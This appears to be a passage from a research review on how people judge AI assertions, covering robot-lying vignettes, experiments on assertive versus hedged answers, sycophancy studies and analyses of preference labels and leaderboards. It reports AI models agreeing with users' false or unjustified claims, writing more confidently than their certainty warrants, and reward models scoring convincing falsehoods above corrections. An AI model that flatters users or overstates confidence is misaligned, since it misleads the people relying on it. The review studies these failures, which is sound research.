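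Kneer recruited 399 people in the United States and analysed the answers of the 333 who met his criteria, such as passing an attention check. When the statement was false, 92% said Ken had lied, whether he was human or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75% said the human had lied and 64% said the robot had, a difference that could be due to chance. On a seven-point scale, people blamed Ken more when the statement was false, but blamed the robot about as much as the human.

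This is some evidence that people don't generally care more about truth when a machine is speaking. If they did, falsity should have increased blame for the robot more than for the human, but it increased both by about the same amount. In both versions, though, Ken says something he believes to be false, whereas the airport study concerned an honest mistake. Participants had little reason to excuse either a human or a robot for lying, but they might still excuse an honest mistake by a clerk and not by a chatbot.

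The story also told participants what the robot thought and why it spoke. They may have accepted for the sake of the story that a robot "thinks" the manager is in her office, but be unwilling to say the same of a chatbot they have used. Even so, participants judged the two versions of Ken differently. When the statement was accidentally true, they were significantly less likely to say that the robot had intended to deceive the guest.

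### A kind lie from a robot

Ken's lie did the guest no good, but one story in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero, Dula and colleagues, 2024) concerns a lie meant to spare someone pain. A woman with late-stage Alzheimer's disease asks her robot carer when her husband will be home. He died about three years ago, but she can't remember this, and being told again may upset her. The robot tells her that he will be home soon.

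The 169 people who read this story gave the robot's behaviour an average rating of 22.7 on a scale from −100 (disapprove) to +100 (approve). Other participants read about a robot that complains while carrying a couch with a colleague, saying for example that it will be sore the next day, although it can't feel anything. They rated its behaviour about as deceptive as the carer's (60.4 and 62.4 out of 100), but gave it an average approval of −39.3. A third group read about a robot housekeeper that secretly films a guest in a rented house, and gave its behaviour an average approval of −74.6.

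People evidently judged these robots on more than how deceptive they were. When Rosero and colleagues asked participants how they would justify the lie about the husband, many mentioned protecting the woman from harm or sparing her feelings. This fits Levine's finding that most people think it is ethical for humans to lie to certain groups, including those who would be confused by the truth. It also suggests that people, at least those who approved of this lie, would allow exceptions to any rule requiring machines to say only true things.

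But the ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 59.4, so many participants must have disapproved. Only 93 of the 169 called the robot's behaviour deceptive, while 38 said it wasn't and 38 weren't sure. About a third didn't explicitly mention the lie when asked which behaviour they had been rating, so some may have been approving of the robot's care in general.

The study had no human carer for comparison, so it can't show whether people are more or less tolerant of kind lies from machines than from people. The three stories also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of kindness. For example, the robot carer had few alternatives to lying, because in the story the woman would probably ask again if it ignored her, whereas the robot with the couch could have kept quiet. A better test would vary only who answers the woman's question and whether the answer is true, comforting,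 or vague (such as "He isn't here at the moment").

### What depends on the answer

The airport study apparently did not specify the stakes. Going to the wrong gate takes a few minutes from a passenger with two hours to spare but may make one with ten minutes miss her flight. The University of Graz's *Norms of Assertion in linguistic Human-AI Interaction (NIHAI)*, which sets out the aims of Kneer's project, lists stakes among the factors the researchers will track, along with the AI system's role and complexity. But no published experiment seems to have varied the stakes of an AI's statement while keeping the statement and the evidence for it the same.

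Such an experiment would help to explain the airport result. If people hold chatbots to a strict truth rule, they should reject the false answer even when the passenger has plenty of time. If they think a chatbot needs better evidence than a clerk, they might accept an answer based on the usual gate when little depends on it, but require live data when the passenger is in a hurry. Tebben's account of assertion would predict a similar pattern for both the chatbot and the clerk, because on that account the evidence a speaker needs depends on what the hearer will use the claim for.

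### Judging the people who built the machine

People sometimes apply different moral standards to humans and machines outside conversation, too. Kneer and Viehoff (2025) studied decisions about how to share scarce resources. According to HERA's summary of their results, people wanted fairness to come first more often when an AI system was deciding than when a human was, even if this somewhat reduced the total benefit. This preference for fairness is not direct evidence of what people expect about truth.

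In another kind of dilemma, the difference depended on how the experimenters described the machine. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, gave 1,002 adults in the United States a story about a runaway mine train carrying four miners. Diverting the train would save them but kill a fifth miner. Participants judged a repairman, a robot, a robot that the company's engineers had programmed, or the engineers. Those who judged the engineers were asked whether the engineers may, and should, program the robot to divert the train.

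| Whom participants judged | Permissible | Should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who programmed the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People's answers about the repairman and the robot did not differ significantly on either question. But mentioning that engineers had programmed the robot reduced the share who thought it was permissible for the robot to divert the train by 9 percentage points, and the share who thought it should do so by 10. Chen and Xie suggest that people apply stricter moral rules when they are reminded of the humans behind a machine.

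Their participants also distinguished between what is permissible and what should happen. Eighty-nine people said that somebody should divert the train even though it was impermissible, and 43 said that diverting it was permissible but nobody should do it. "Should" is therefore ambiguous for actions as well as assertions, and experimenters who compare people with chatbots will need to ask both questions.

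Chen and Xie's summary of earlier work also offers some support for the idea that people make excuses for each other but not for machines. In experiments by Malle and colleagues, participants sympathised with the humans' situation and so blamed them less, but did not do the same for robots. Kneer found no such difference for the lying receptionist, but Ken's situation gave participants little to sympathise with. A clerk who honestly names the wrong gate may draw more sympathy, as a repairman facing a terrible choice does, though much less is at stake.

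The effect of mentioning the engineers could matter for ratings of AI answers, because raters know that a company built the assistant and may know that the company will use their choices to change how it behaves. They could therefore be judging what the company should teach the assistant to say, and might be less forgiving than someone who asks a chatbot for a gate number. It is unknown whether this would make them stricter about falsehood, since the mine-train story involves no assertion. An experiment could test this by adding a version of the airport story in which the airline's engineers have trained the chatbot to name the usual gate whenever it has no live data.

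## Experiments that change the wording and tone of AI answers

Unlike participants in the story experiments, raters of real AI answers must judge for themselves what is true, and the way an answer is written may affect how well they do this. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* by having AI models answer the same kinds of request in different tones and comparing how many errors people noticed.

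Each request was for a summary of a news article, a product description, or instructions for an everyday task. A hidden instruction set the tone. One version told the model to write "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if it knew the topic well, and another told it to be cautious and uncertain, as if it didn't. Two more versions asked for simple or complex language, and a baseline had no such instruction. Five models wrote 1,500 answers in total. One group of crowd-workers marked the errors in each answer, with instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. A second group scored the answers' overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third confirmed that the tones came across as intended.

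The hidden instructions might also have changed how many errors the models really made, so the researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error:

| Tone | Crowd-workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd-workers marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, even though the researchers found the most errors there. If everything the crowd-workers marked was a real error, they caught over half of the errors in cautious answers, about a fifth in ordinary ones and less than a tenth in assertive ones. They also tended to miss it when an assertive answer misreported material in the request, such as an article to be summarised.

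The researchers' own percentages are imprecise because the 300 answers were divided among five versions, or about 60 each. The difference between 12.5% and 24.6% therefore comes from seven or eight answers. The researchers also expected a particular result, and they acknowledge that their check was not strictly unbiased. But neither problem could easily explain why crowd-workers found errors in 2% of the assertive answers while the researchers found them in 25%.

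A more serious complication is that the cautious instruction changed what the models said as well as how they said it. Refusals rose from 3.5% of answers in the baseline version to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the figures above and report that including them doesn't significantly change the conclusions. The remaining cautious answers also tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims. For example, when asked how to make sloe gin, one model with the assertive instruction gave a recipe. With the cautious instruction, it wrote that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people miss more errors in answers written to sound authoritative, but weaker evidence that confident phrasing alone is responsible.

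Crowd-workers also missed more repetition in assertive answers, marking it in 1.2% of them, while the researchers marked it in 10.5%. Noticing repetition takes no outside knowledge, so an assertive tone may make people read less critically in general, not just make them more willing to believe what they read.

### Which errors lower the score

Assertive answers received slightly higher quality scores than the baseline, and cautious ones received the lowest. Assertiveness and quality were highly correlated across all the answers (0.68), but this probably overstates how much people like confidence. The third group of crowd-workers rated how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and an answer is persuasive partly because it is good.

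In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowd-workers mark ten kinds of error in 900 answers, while another group scored the answers' quality by whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score, using lasso regression, a form of linear regression that drops predictors which contribute little. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors and misreporting the request lowered it much less. Four kinds of error made no difference, but they were too rare for this to be strong evidence.

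Raters who give high scores to false answers may not care very much about truth, or they may have missed the falsehoods. A high score shows that a rater values something else more than truth only if she noticed the falsehood and preferred the answer anyway because it was clear, friendly or useful. If she missed it, we can infer nothing about her values, except perhaps how much effort she thinks checking is worth.

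The regression can't distinguish raters who cared little about factual errors from raters who didn't notice them. A refusal is easy to see, but finding a factual error usually takes some research, and nobody asked the people scoring quality to do any. Hosking and colleagues paid them £0.30 for each pair of answers, a median of over £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent less than a minute and a half reading the request and scoring both answers. Raters who worked this fast must have missed many errors, however much they cared about them.

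The low weight may also come partly from the error labels, because the crowd-workers who supplied them were probably missing most factual errors themselves. The regression compares answers they marked as false with answers they didn't, and if the second group also contains many false answers, the difference between the groups shrinks. Agreement between crowd-workers was lowest for factual errors (0.64, where 1 would be perfect) and highest for refusals (0.94). The ranking of errors in the regression may therefore reflect how easy each error is to see as much as how much people mind it.

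Even the marks for factual errors partly reflected raters' general impressions. To test crowd-workers' attention, the researchers sometimes showed them an answer that the same model had written to a different request. Such an answer is irrelevant but no less accurate, and the researchers had told them to judge accuracy regardless of the request. The crowd-workers still marked more factual errors in these answers. Raters who dislike an answer may therefore think it less accurate, just as Turri's participants thought a false statement less polite.

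### Hedges and reliance

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, avoided the main weakness of the hidden instructions by changing only the opening words of an answer. Their 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine, using any resources they liked. Some had no AI system. The others saw answers based on those of Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, half of them wrong. In the plain version, every answer began with "Yes" or "No". In two other versions, half of the answers began with a hedge instead, in the first person in one version ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me...") and in a general form in the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like..."). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedging was unrelated to whether an answer was right.

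| | No AI | Plain answers | First-person hedges | General hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Gave the correct answer | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

First-person hedges made people significantly less likely to agree with the AI and more likely to answer correctly. General hedges had smaller effects, which could have been due to chance.

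The benefit came from the questions the AI got wrong. On those, 64.7% of people without AI answered correctly, but only 33.0% of those who saw plain AI answers did. Among people who saw first-person hedges, accuracy on these questions was 43.6% when the answer had no hedge and 52.0% when it had one. Among those who saw general hedges, it was 32.8% without a hedge and 48.0% with one. When the AI was right, hedging reduced accuracy by 3 percentage points in the first-person version and by almost 12 in the general one. A few opening words evidently changed what people accepted as true, but Kim and colleagues call this breakdown exploratory, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain.

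Hedges seem to have worked partly by prompting people to check. In the first-person version, 34.1% of people reported searching the internet when the answer had a hedge, compared with 23.0% when it didn't. A rater with a minute and a half is unlikely to do such a search, and may just take the hedge as a sign of a worse answer.

Participants were also less willing to use the system with first-person hedges, although it led them to more correct answers than the plain one. If raters react the same way, they will favour the version that misleads them more often. But the experiment doesn't show that they would, because participants rated the whole system at the end rather than individual answers. General hedges didn't make participants less willing to use the system, so people may object less to uncertainty than to an assistant that keeps saying it isn't sure.

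The choice of phrase can matter a great deal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer that began with each of a long list of phrases. These are some of them:

| Opening phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
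| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages in the list are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. With so few, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance, but the gap between "not sure" and "sure" can't be. That second gap is also far larger than any effect Kim and colleagues found, probably because they measured agreement with the AI, which can happen without relying on it. Their participants could look up the answer and still agree with the AI, and even those who never saw the AI's answers matched them 58% of the time.

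### Whether confident wording is a sign of truth

Trusting a confident answer would be reasonable if models wrote more confidently when they were more likely to be right. People who sound confident without good evidence can lose credibility, which gives them a reason to be careful. But raters can't penalize a model's unjustified confidence in this way if they never learn which answers were false.

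Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, compared how assertive a model's explanations sounded with how certain the model was, using political statements that fact-checkers had judged true or false. They measured certainty by estimating the probability the model gave to its own verdict, which users normally can't see. People's impressions of assertiveness were only weakly related to the model's certainty. When certainty was low, the explanations were still far more assertive than was warranted.

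More recent models don't seem to have solved this. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, mainly studied models that write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. One of these, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, correctly answered 63% of competition mathematics problems but only 6% of expert-level questions from many fields. The decisiveness of its wording, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.83 to 0.68. In matched comparisons, training a model to reason didn't make its wording a better guide to its certainty. The scores describe the models' reasoning, not their final answers, and all seven models are open and older than the leading systems of late 2026. Still, a rater who took decisive wording as a sign of truth would have learned very little about which of these questions the model had got right.

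### Length and complexity

Raters may also prefer longer answers. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, quality scores rose with length until repetition became a problem. But the researchers didn't vary length themselves, and a longer answer may well be better, for instance because it includes a step that a shorter one leaves out. Crowd-workers marked more factual errors in both the shortest and the longest answers. Long answers contain more claims that could be wrong. The short answers may have been worse in general, or only looked worse.

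An experimenter could isolate the effect of length by padding an answer with sentences that make no new claims. If the padded version scored higher, raters would be rewarding length itself. The same method would help explain the results on assertiveness, since the cautious answers were also shorter and people may have been reacting to their length.

Hosking and colleagues varied the complexity of the language in AI answers. They found factual errors in 25.0% of the simple answers and 18.6% of the complex ones, while crowd-workers found errors in 5.1% and 4.4%. Complex answers also scored slightly higher for quality than the baseline. If the difference in accuracy between simple and complex answers is real (it amounts to only about four answers), raters who were impressed by complex language would have favoured the more accurate answers without checking the facts. A preference for style doesn't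 always lead raters to less accurate answers, and whether it does may depend on which models wrote them.

### Agreement with the user

Users have a reason to want an answer to be true when it takes their side. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this using four posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had blamed the poster in all four cases, but OpenAI's GPT-4o had not. In the first experiment, 804 people imagined being the poster and read either GPT-4o's reply or a rewritten one that gave the forum's verdict and arguments in GPT-4o's style.

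In the second experiment, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were when the AI agreed with them. The scales ran from 1 to 7, except for trust, which ran from 0 to 7.

| Rating | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
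|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to use it again | +0.83 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |

People preferred the AI that agreed with them, even though it left them less inclined to apologise. The preference was modest. In the second experiment, the agreeing AI's quality rating was 0.46 points, or 9%, higher, which implies that the disagreeing AI scored about 5 out of 7. That seems a fairly good score for an AI that had criticised the user for eight rounds.

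It is less clear that people preferred agreement to *accuracy*. In the second experiment, the researchers told the disagreeing AI to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user described. They had deliberately asked for ambiguous disputes, so many participants must have been at least partly in the right. Some may have rated the disagreeing AI lower because it was unfair. This is less of a problem in the first experiment, where the disagreeing reply followed the forum's judgement. But even there, the standard was most commenters' opinion rather than a verifiable fact.

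The version of the paper published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added an experiment with 801 people. Everyone read an AI-written reply about one of the four imagined conflicts, but half believed that another person had written it. Agreement again made people feel more in the right, by 1.55 points, and the supposed author made no significant difference. The paper reports that people in all three experiments also rated the agreeing replies higher in quality. In the airport study, by contrast, people seemed stricter with a chatbot than with a clerk, but they were told whether the answer was right, while people in these conflicts had to decide for themselves.

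### Warmth without agreement

The friendly reply to the teacher in the first section both agreed with her about the Great Wall and sounded warm. In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied these two features separately. Half of the participants read replies in a neutral style, and the other half read the same content in the casual tone of a close friend.

The warm tone did not significantly change how far people thought they were in the right or whether they wanted to repair the relationship. It raised their trust in the AI's morals by 0.41 points when the reply disagreed with them, but did not raise it when the reply agreed. The published coefficients imply that agreement raised moral trust by about 0.6 points in neutral replies and had almost no effect in warm ones (0.61 − 0.63 = −0.02). They also imply that agreement raised willingness to use the AI again by 0.83 points in neutral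 replies and 0.26 points in warm ones. These calculations assume that the regression took neutral replies as its baseline, which fits the paper's averages.

These results suggest that a friendly tone can make up for much of the trust an assistant loses by disagreeing. The evidence is fairly weak, because the effect on willingness to use the AI again barely reached statistical significance, and the paper reports no such effect on ratings of quality, the measure closest to a preference label. If the pattern holds, asking people to choose between a curt correction and a friendly falsehood makes them seem to care less about truth than they do. The teacher might trust an assistant that corrected her kindly about as much as one that agreed with her.

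### Telling missed falsehoods from tolerated ones

In the experiments on agreement, participants whose AI took their side often described it as "objective" or "fair", and did so about as often as those whose AI disagreed with them. They don't seem to have knowingly chosen flattery over honest advice. In the later experiment, Cheng and colleagues found that agreement influenced people more when they thought the adviser was objective.

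People seem more likely to have missed the fault than to have tolerated it, but the experiments can't confirm this. The reply changed people's minds about the conflict before they rated its quality, so those who rated it highly may have done so because they now thought it was correct. Or they may have liked it because it flattered them, and then called it objective to justify liking it.

Kim's experiment gives clearer evidence that people miss falsehoods. When participants saw a plain answer that was wrong, about two thirds gave the same wrong answer. They had no reason to submit an answer they knew was false, so most of them must have believed it. But nobody rated the individual answers, so we don't know how participants who spotted the error would have rated the wrong ones.

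Researchers could ask raters to look for errors before scoring an answer. Hosking and colleagues asked the people who marked errors to score quality too, and their scores were more closely related to the errors than those of people who judged only quality. Some raters might therefore penalise errors more if they looked for them. But Hosking and colleagues attribute the difference to priming, meaning that a list of errors makes people think errors are what matters. People may also adjust their scores to match the errors they have just marked. In either case, asking about errors changes the preference researchers are trying to measure.

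A better design would tell a random half of the raters the relevant fact before they choose. In the teacher's case, that half would learn that nobody can see the Great Wall from the Moon with the naked eye, and then all the raters would choose between the curt correction and the friendly reply that repeats the myth. Suppose 70% of the uninformed raters and 25% of the informed raters chose the friendly reply. The 25% would be tolerating the falsehood, and the 45-point difference would come from raters who had missed it. If 65% of the informed raters still chose the friendly reply, missed errors would account for only 5 points.

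The experimenter would also have to avoid hinting that the task is about accuracy. One way is to give both groups several facts about the topic but include the decisive one for only one group. Afterwards, the experimenter could ask the informed raters whether each reply was accurate, to check that they had made the connection. A second pair of replies, in which the correction is as warm as the falsehood, would show whether raters who tolerated the myth did so because it was kindly worded or because of something else in the reply, such as the classroom activities.

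## Statistical studies of what predicts preference labels

Very large numbers of preference labels already exist, so researchers can look for patterns in them without running a new experiment. Researchers describe how the two answers in each pair differ, then estimate how much each kind of difference affects raters' choices. The drawback is that nobody controlled these differences.

### From choices to weights

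The researcher starts by scoring every answer on a list of features, such as whether it is true and how polite it is. For each pair, she subtracts answer B's scores from answer A's. She then fits a logistic regression, which turns the differences into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\sum_i w_i (A_i - B_i)\right)}$$

Here A_i and B_i are the two answers' scores on feature i, and w_i is that feature's weight. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the raters' actual choices most probable. If the weighted differences add up to zero, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen, and A's chance rises towards 100% as the sum grows.

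Suppose the weights are 1.0 for truth, 0.7 for agreement with the user and 0.4 for politeness. These numbers are invented. In the case of the teacher and the Great Wall, they give:

| Feature | Weight | Curt correction (A) | Friendly falsehood (B) | Weight × (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | +1.0 |
| Agreement with the user | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | −0.7 |
| Politeness | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | −0.4 |

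The sum is −0.1, so the correction wins 1/(1 + e^0.1) ≈ 47.5% of the time. Truth has the largest single weight, but agreement and politeness together outweigh it. If the correction were as polite as the falsehood, the sum would be 0.3 and the correction would win 57% of the time. If the answers differed only in truth, the true one would win 73% of the time. A large weight for truth is therefore not evidence that truth takes priority over other features.

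Each feature's weight in the formula also stays the same regardless of the other features. But some raters may enjoy a friendly tone in accurate answers and stop caring about it once they notice a falsehood. A model without extra terms for such combinations would average the two reactions and could predict the teacher's case badly.

It is also hard to estimate separate weights for features that tend to occur together. Suppose, ignoring politeness, that in every pair the false answer agrees with the user and the true one doesn't, and that raters prefer the true answer 57% of the time. Weights of 1.0 for truth and 0.7 for agreement would fit this result. Weights of 0.3 and 0, which describe raters who don't care about agreement, would fit equally well, as would weights of 0 and −0.3, which describe raters who don't care about truth but dislike agreement. Telling these possibilities apart requires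 pairs from conversations in which the user was right. Real collections do contain such conversations, but the more closely two features are correlated, the less certain the estimates of their separate weights are.

### Truth and agreement in Anthropic's labels

Sharma and colleagues applied this method to 15,000 pairs of answers from a public collection made by the AI company Anthropic, in which crowd-workers had picked the more helpful answer. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers on 23 features, including truthfulness, authoritativeness, politeness and closeness to the user's beliefs. GPT-4 could also call a tie, so each difference was +1, 0 or −1.

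The fitted model used a short list of describable features and correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices in pairs held back for testing. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data and given the full text, correctly predicted about 72%.

With other features equal, raters were more likely to choose an answer if it was more truthful or if it matched the user's beliefs. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points (from 50% to 56%). That corresponds to a weight of about 0.24, much smaller than the invented weights above. When Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis without parts of the data or single features, matching the user's beliefs was always one of the strongest predictors, although an authoritative tone was sometimes stronger.

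GPT-4 could judge agreement more easily than truth, so its labeling errors could make agreement look more important to the crowd-workers than truth even if they cared more about truth. Suppose raters give truth a weight of 1.0, so that they choose the true answer 73% of the time when nothing else differs. If GPT-4 identifies the true answer in only three quarters of these pairs, the answer it labels "more truthful" wins 62% of the time (0.75 × 0.73 + 0.25 × 0.27), and the estimated weight falls to about 0.47. Agreement, with a real weight of 0.7 and accurate labels, would then look more important than truth.

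The error could also inflate the weight for truth. GPT-4, like the raters, may have taken answers to be accurate because they were detailed and well written. Its "truthful" label would then partly measure how truthful an answer looked, which should predict choices better than truth itself. Sharma and colleagues checked GPT-4's labels by hand and were satisfied with them. They also got similar results with labels from Anthropic's Claude 2, but the two models may well make the same mistakes about what is true.

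### Corrections against convincing falsehoods

Ordinary pairs of responses seldom isolate the conflict between truth and agreement with the user, so Sharma and colleagues also constructed pairs that did. They collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. The easiest level includes the claim that an object at rest has no energy, and the hardest includes the claim that a tangent touches a curve at exactly one point. In each case, a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment.

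Five crowd-workers without internet access compared a convincing answer that agreed with a user's misconception with a correction that explained the mistake. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder. The crowd-workers hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so the agreeing answer didn't particularly flatter them. Those who chose it had probably been persuaded by it, which fits the evidence from the experiments on tone that people often miss falsehoods.

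Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, adding a curt correction to the comparison. The reward model scored the convincing falsehood above the curt correction for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored the explained correction above the falsehood, though at the hardest level the falsehood scored higher 45% of the time. Since the two corrections were equally true, how often the falsehood scored higher depended heavily on features of the correction other than its truth.

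The 95% figure doesn't measure what people prefer, because the crowd-workers never saw the curt corrections and Anthropic had trained this reward model partly on AI judgements. The falsehoods were also unusually polished, since the researchers had generated 4,096 versions of each and kept the one that another reward model scored highest.

### Features that affect votes

Most of the other studies use votes or ratings from the people who were talking to the AI system. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compared people's choices in real conversations with those of 32 language models. It found that people were less sensitive to errors, favoured answers that supported their own position, and clearly disliked it when a model admitted its limits.

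This dislike can lead raters to prefer false answers in a way that a "truthful" feature may not capture. A model that doesn't know the answer can guess or say that it doesn't know. If raters mark down the admission and can't tell that the guess is wrong, they will prefer the guess, even if they would never knowingly choose a falsehood.

A list of features made in advance can also leave out important ones. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to find features on which the answers in a dataset consistently differ. They then tested which features predicted the labels. Across seven datasets, a few features accounted for most of what the method could predict. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, put the number at five to ten per dataset and gave "provides a multi-paragraph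 response using headers" as an example.

One learned feature was refusals. Users of LMArena, a website where people vote on AI answers, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Movva and colleagues had not asked about refusals in advance, so this result supports the finding about admissions without depending on the same list of features.

Their method also separates what a dataset could reveal about preferences from what its raters preferred. If both answers in nearly every pair are accurate, the labels can't show how much raters mind falsehood. Even where accuracy varies, the method may have trouble detecting it, because a false sentence such as "You can see the Great Wall from the Moon" looks much like its denial, whereas headings are visible in the text. If truth were missing from a short list of learned features, that would therefore be weak evidence that raters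 ignore it.

### What people say they want and what they reward

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares people's ratings of AI answers with what the same people said they wanted. It uses PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people held several conversations with AI models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. Before the conversations, participants rated how important various qualities were to them. Being factual and informative averaged 88.7 out of 100, almost as high as being helpful and relevant (89.6).

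The researchers measured twelve features of each answer's text and estimated how the ratings changed with each one, holding constant the other features, the message, the model that wrote the answer, and the answer's position on the screen. The table shows the change in rating for a one standard deviation increase in each feature.

| Feature | Change in rating (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
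| Similarity to the user's message | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Words of caution | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

Length had the strongest association with preference, although nobody had asked participants how much they cared about it. None of the listed features measures truth. The feature intended to capture factual content counted numbers and capitalised words, and it was almost unrelated to how factual participants thought an answer was. Participants did think longer answers were more factual. Some of those answers probably did contain more facts, so the weight for length may partly reflect a preference for information, and perhaps for accuracy.

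The AI model and screen position alone explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings, and adding the twelve features raised this to only 25.6%. Models differ in accuracy as well as style, and this analysis can't separate the effects of the two.

However, participants who said that a quality was relatively important to them gave higher ratings to models that other participants had perceived as strong on that quality. Chen and colleagues did not find this relationship when they used their text measures instead of other participants' perceptions. People may therefore reward the qualities they say they value, but recognise them by signs that the text measures don't capture.

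*Style Over Substance* (2025) compared errors with other faults more directly and found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. This ranking is ambiguous in the same way as the one Hosking and colleagues found, because brevity and bad grammar are easier to see than factual errors.

### Adjusting a leaderboard for style

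Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena, ranks AI models by the votes of visitors, who send a message to two models and pick the better answer. The ranking gives each model a strength score and uses the formula above, with the gap between the two models' scores as the sum. In 2024 LMSYS, the organisation behind the site, added differences in length and formatting to this sum. Its *Does style matter?* (2024) presents the adjustment as a way to separate style from substance, and raises the question of why GPT-4o-mini had ranked so high and Claude so low.

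In an invented example, model A beats model B in 60% of votes, which corresponds to a sum of 0.41. If A's longer and more heavily formatted answers contribute 0.5, the remaining gap in strength is −0.09. The adjusted ranking would put B slightly ahead, and A would be expected to win 48% of votes if both models' answers had the same style. LMSYS reports that style had a strong effect and that adjusting for it changed the real ranking.

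The adjustment shows that votes reflect more than substance. The adjusted results still include the effects of relevance, reasoning, willingness to answer and everything else the formula leaves out, so they aren't a measure of truth. The adjustment may also remove some substance. If a model's answers are longer because they include a necessary warning, the adjustment can mistake a preference for the warning for a preference for length.

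Later versions have the same problem with tone. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, adds the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment to the style features. Arena warns that the analysis is observational and that a positive tone may go with better answers. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes Scale AI's competing leaderboard, which also adjusts for how long the answer takes to load. Loading time is more clearly a distraction, since a slow connection doesn't make an answer less accurate.

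### When raters reward agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization* examines agreement more closely by considering whether the user's claim deserved it. The researchers used an AI grader to judge the claim and how far each answer validated it, and the grader matched the human verdict on about 92% of test examples. They then calculated a margin, which is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other minus the share in which it was less agreeable. A positive margin means that raters tended to choose agreement.

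| User's claim | Anthropic's crowd-workers | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The second row is not evidence that raters like flattery, because agreeing with a valid claim is accurate. The last two rows are more informative because they compare the same kind of topic. Anthropic's crowd-workers and the raters in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries, were less inclined to choose agreement when the claim was invalid than when it was contested, but Chatbot Arena voters were not.

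The Arena figure is uncertain because the researchers required only about 100 examples in each category, and chance could move a margin based on so few by more than 10 points. The margins also aren't adjusted for other features, so the more agreeable answers may have won because they were clearer or more complete. None of the eight combinations of claim and topic that the paper highlights covers invalid factual claims, such as the teacher's mistake about the Great Wall.

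The same analysis provides rare evidence on how stakes affect the preference for agreement. On Chatbot Arena, the margin rose from 7.8 points when little depended on the user's claim to 16.3 when a lot did. Among Anthropic's crowd-workers it fell from 12.5 to 2.9, and in Community Alignment it stayed close to zero. Perhaps Chatbot Arena visitors with a serious problem of their own want more support, while crowd-workers who only imagine being the user become more careful. But high-stakes claims probably concern different topics from low-stakes ones, and the analysis doesn't adjust for this.

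### Soft wording and soft advice

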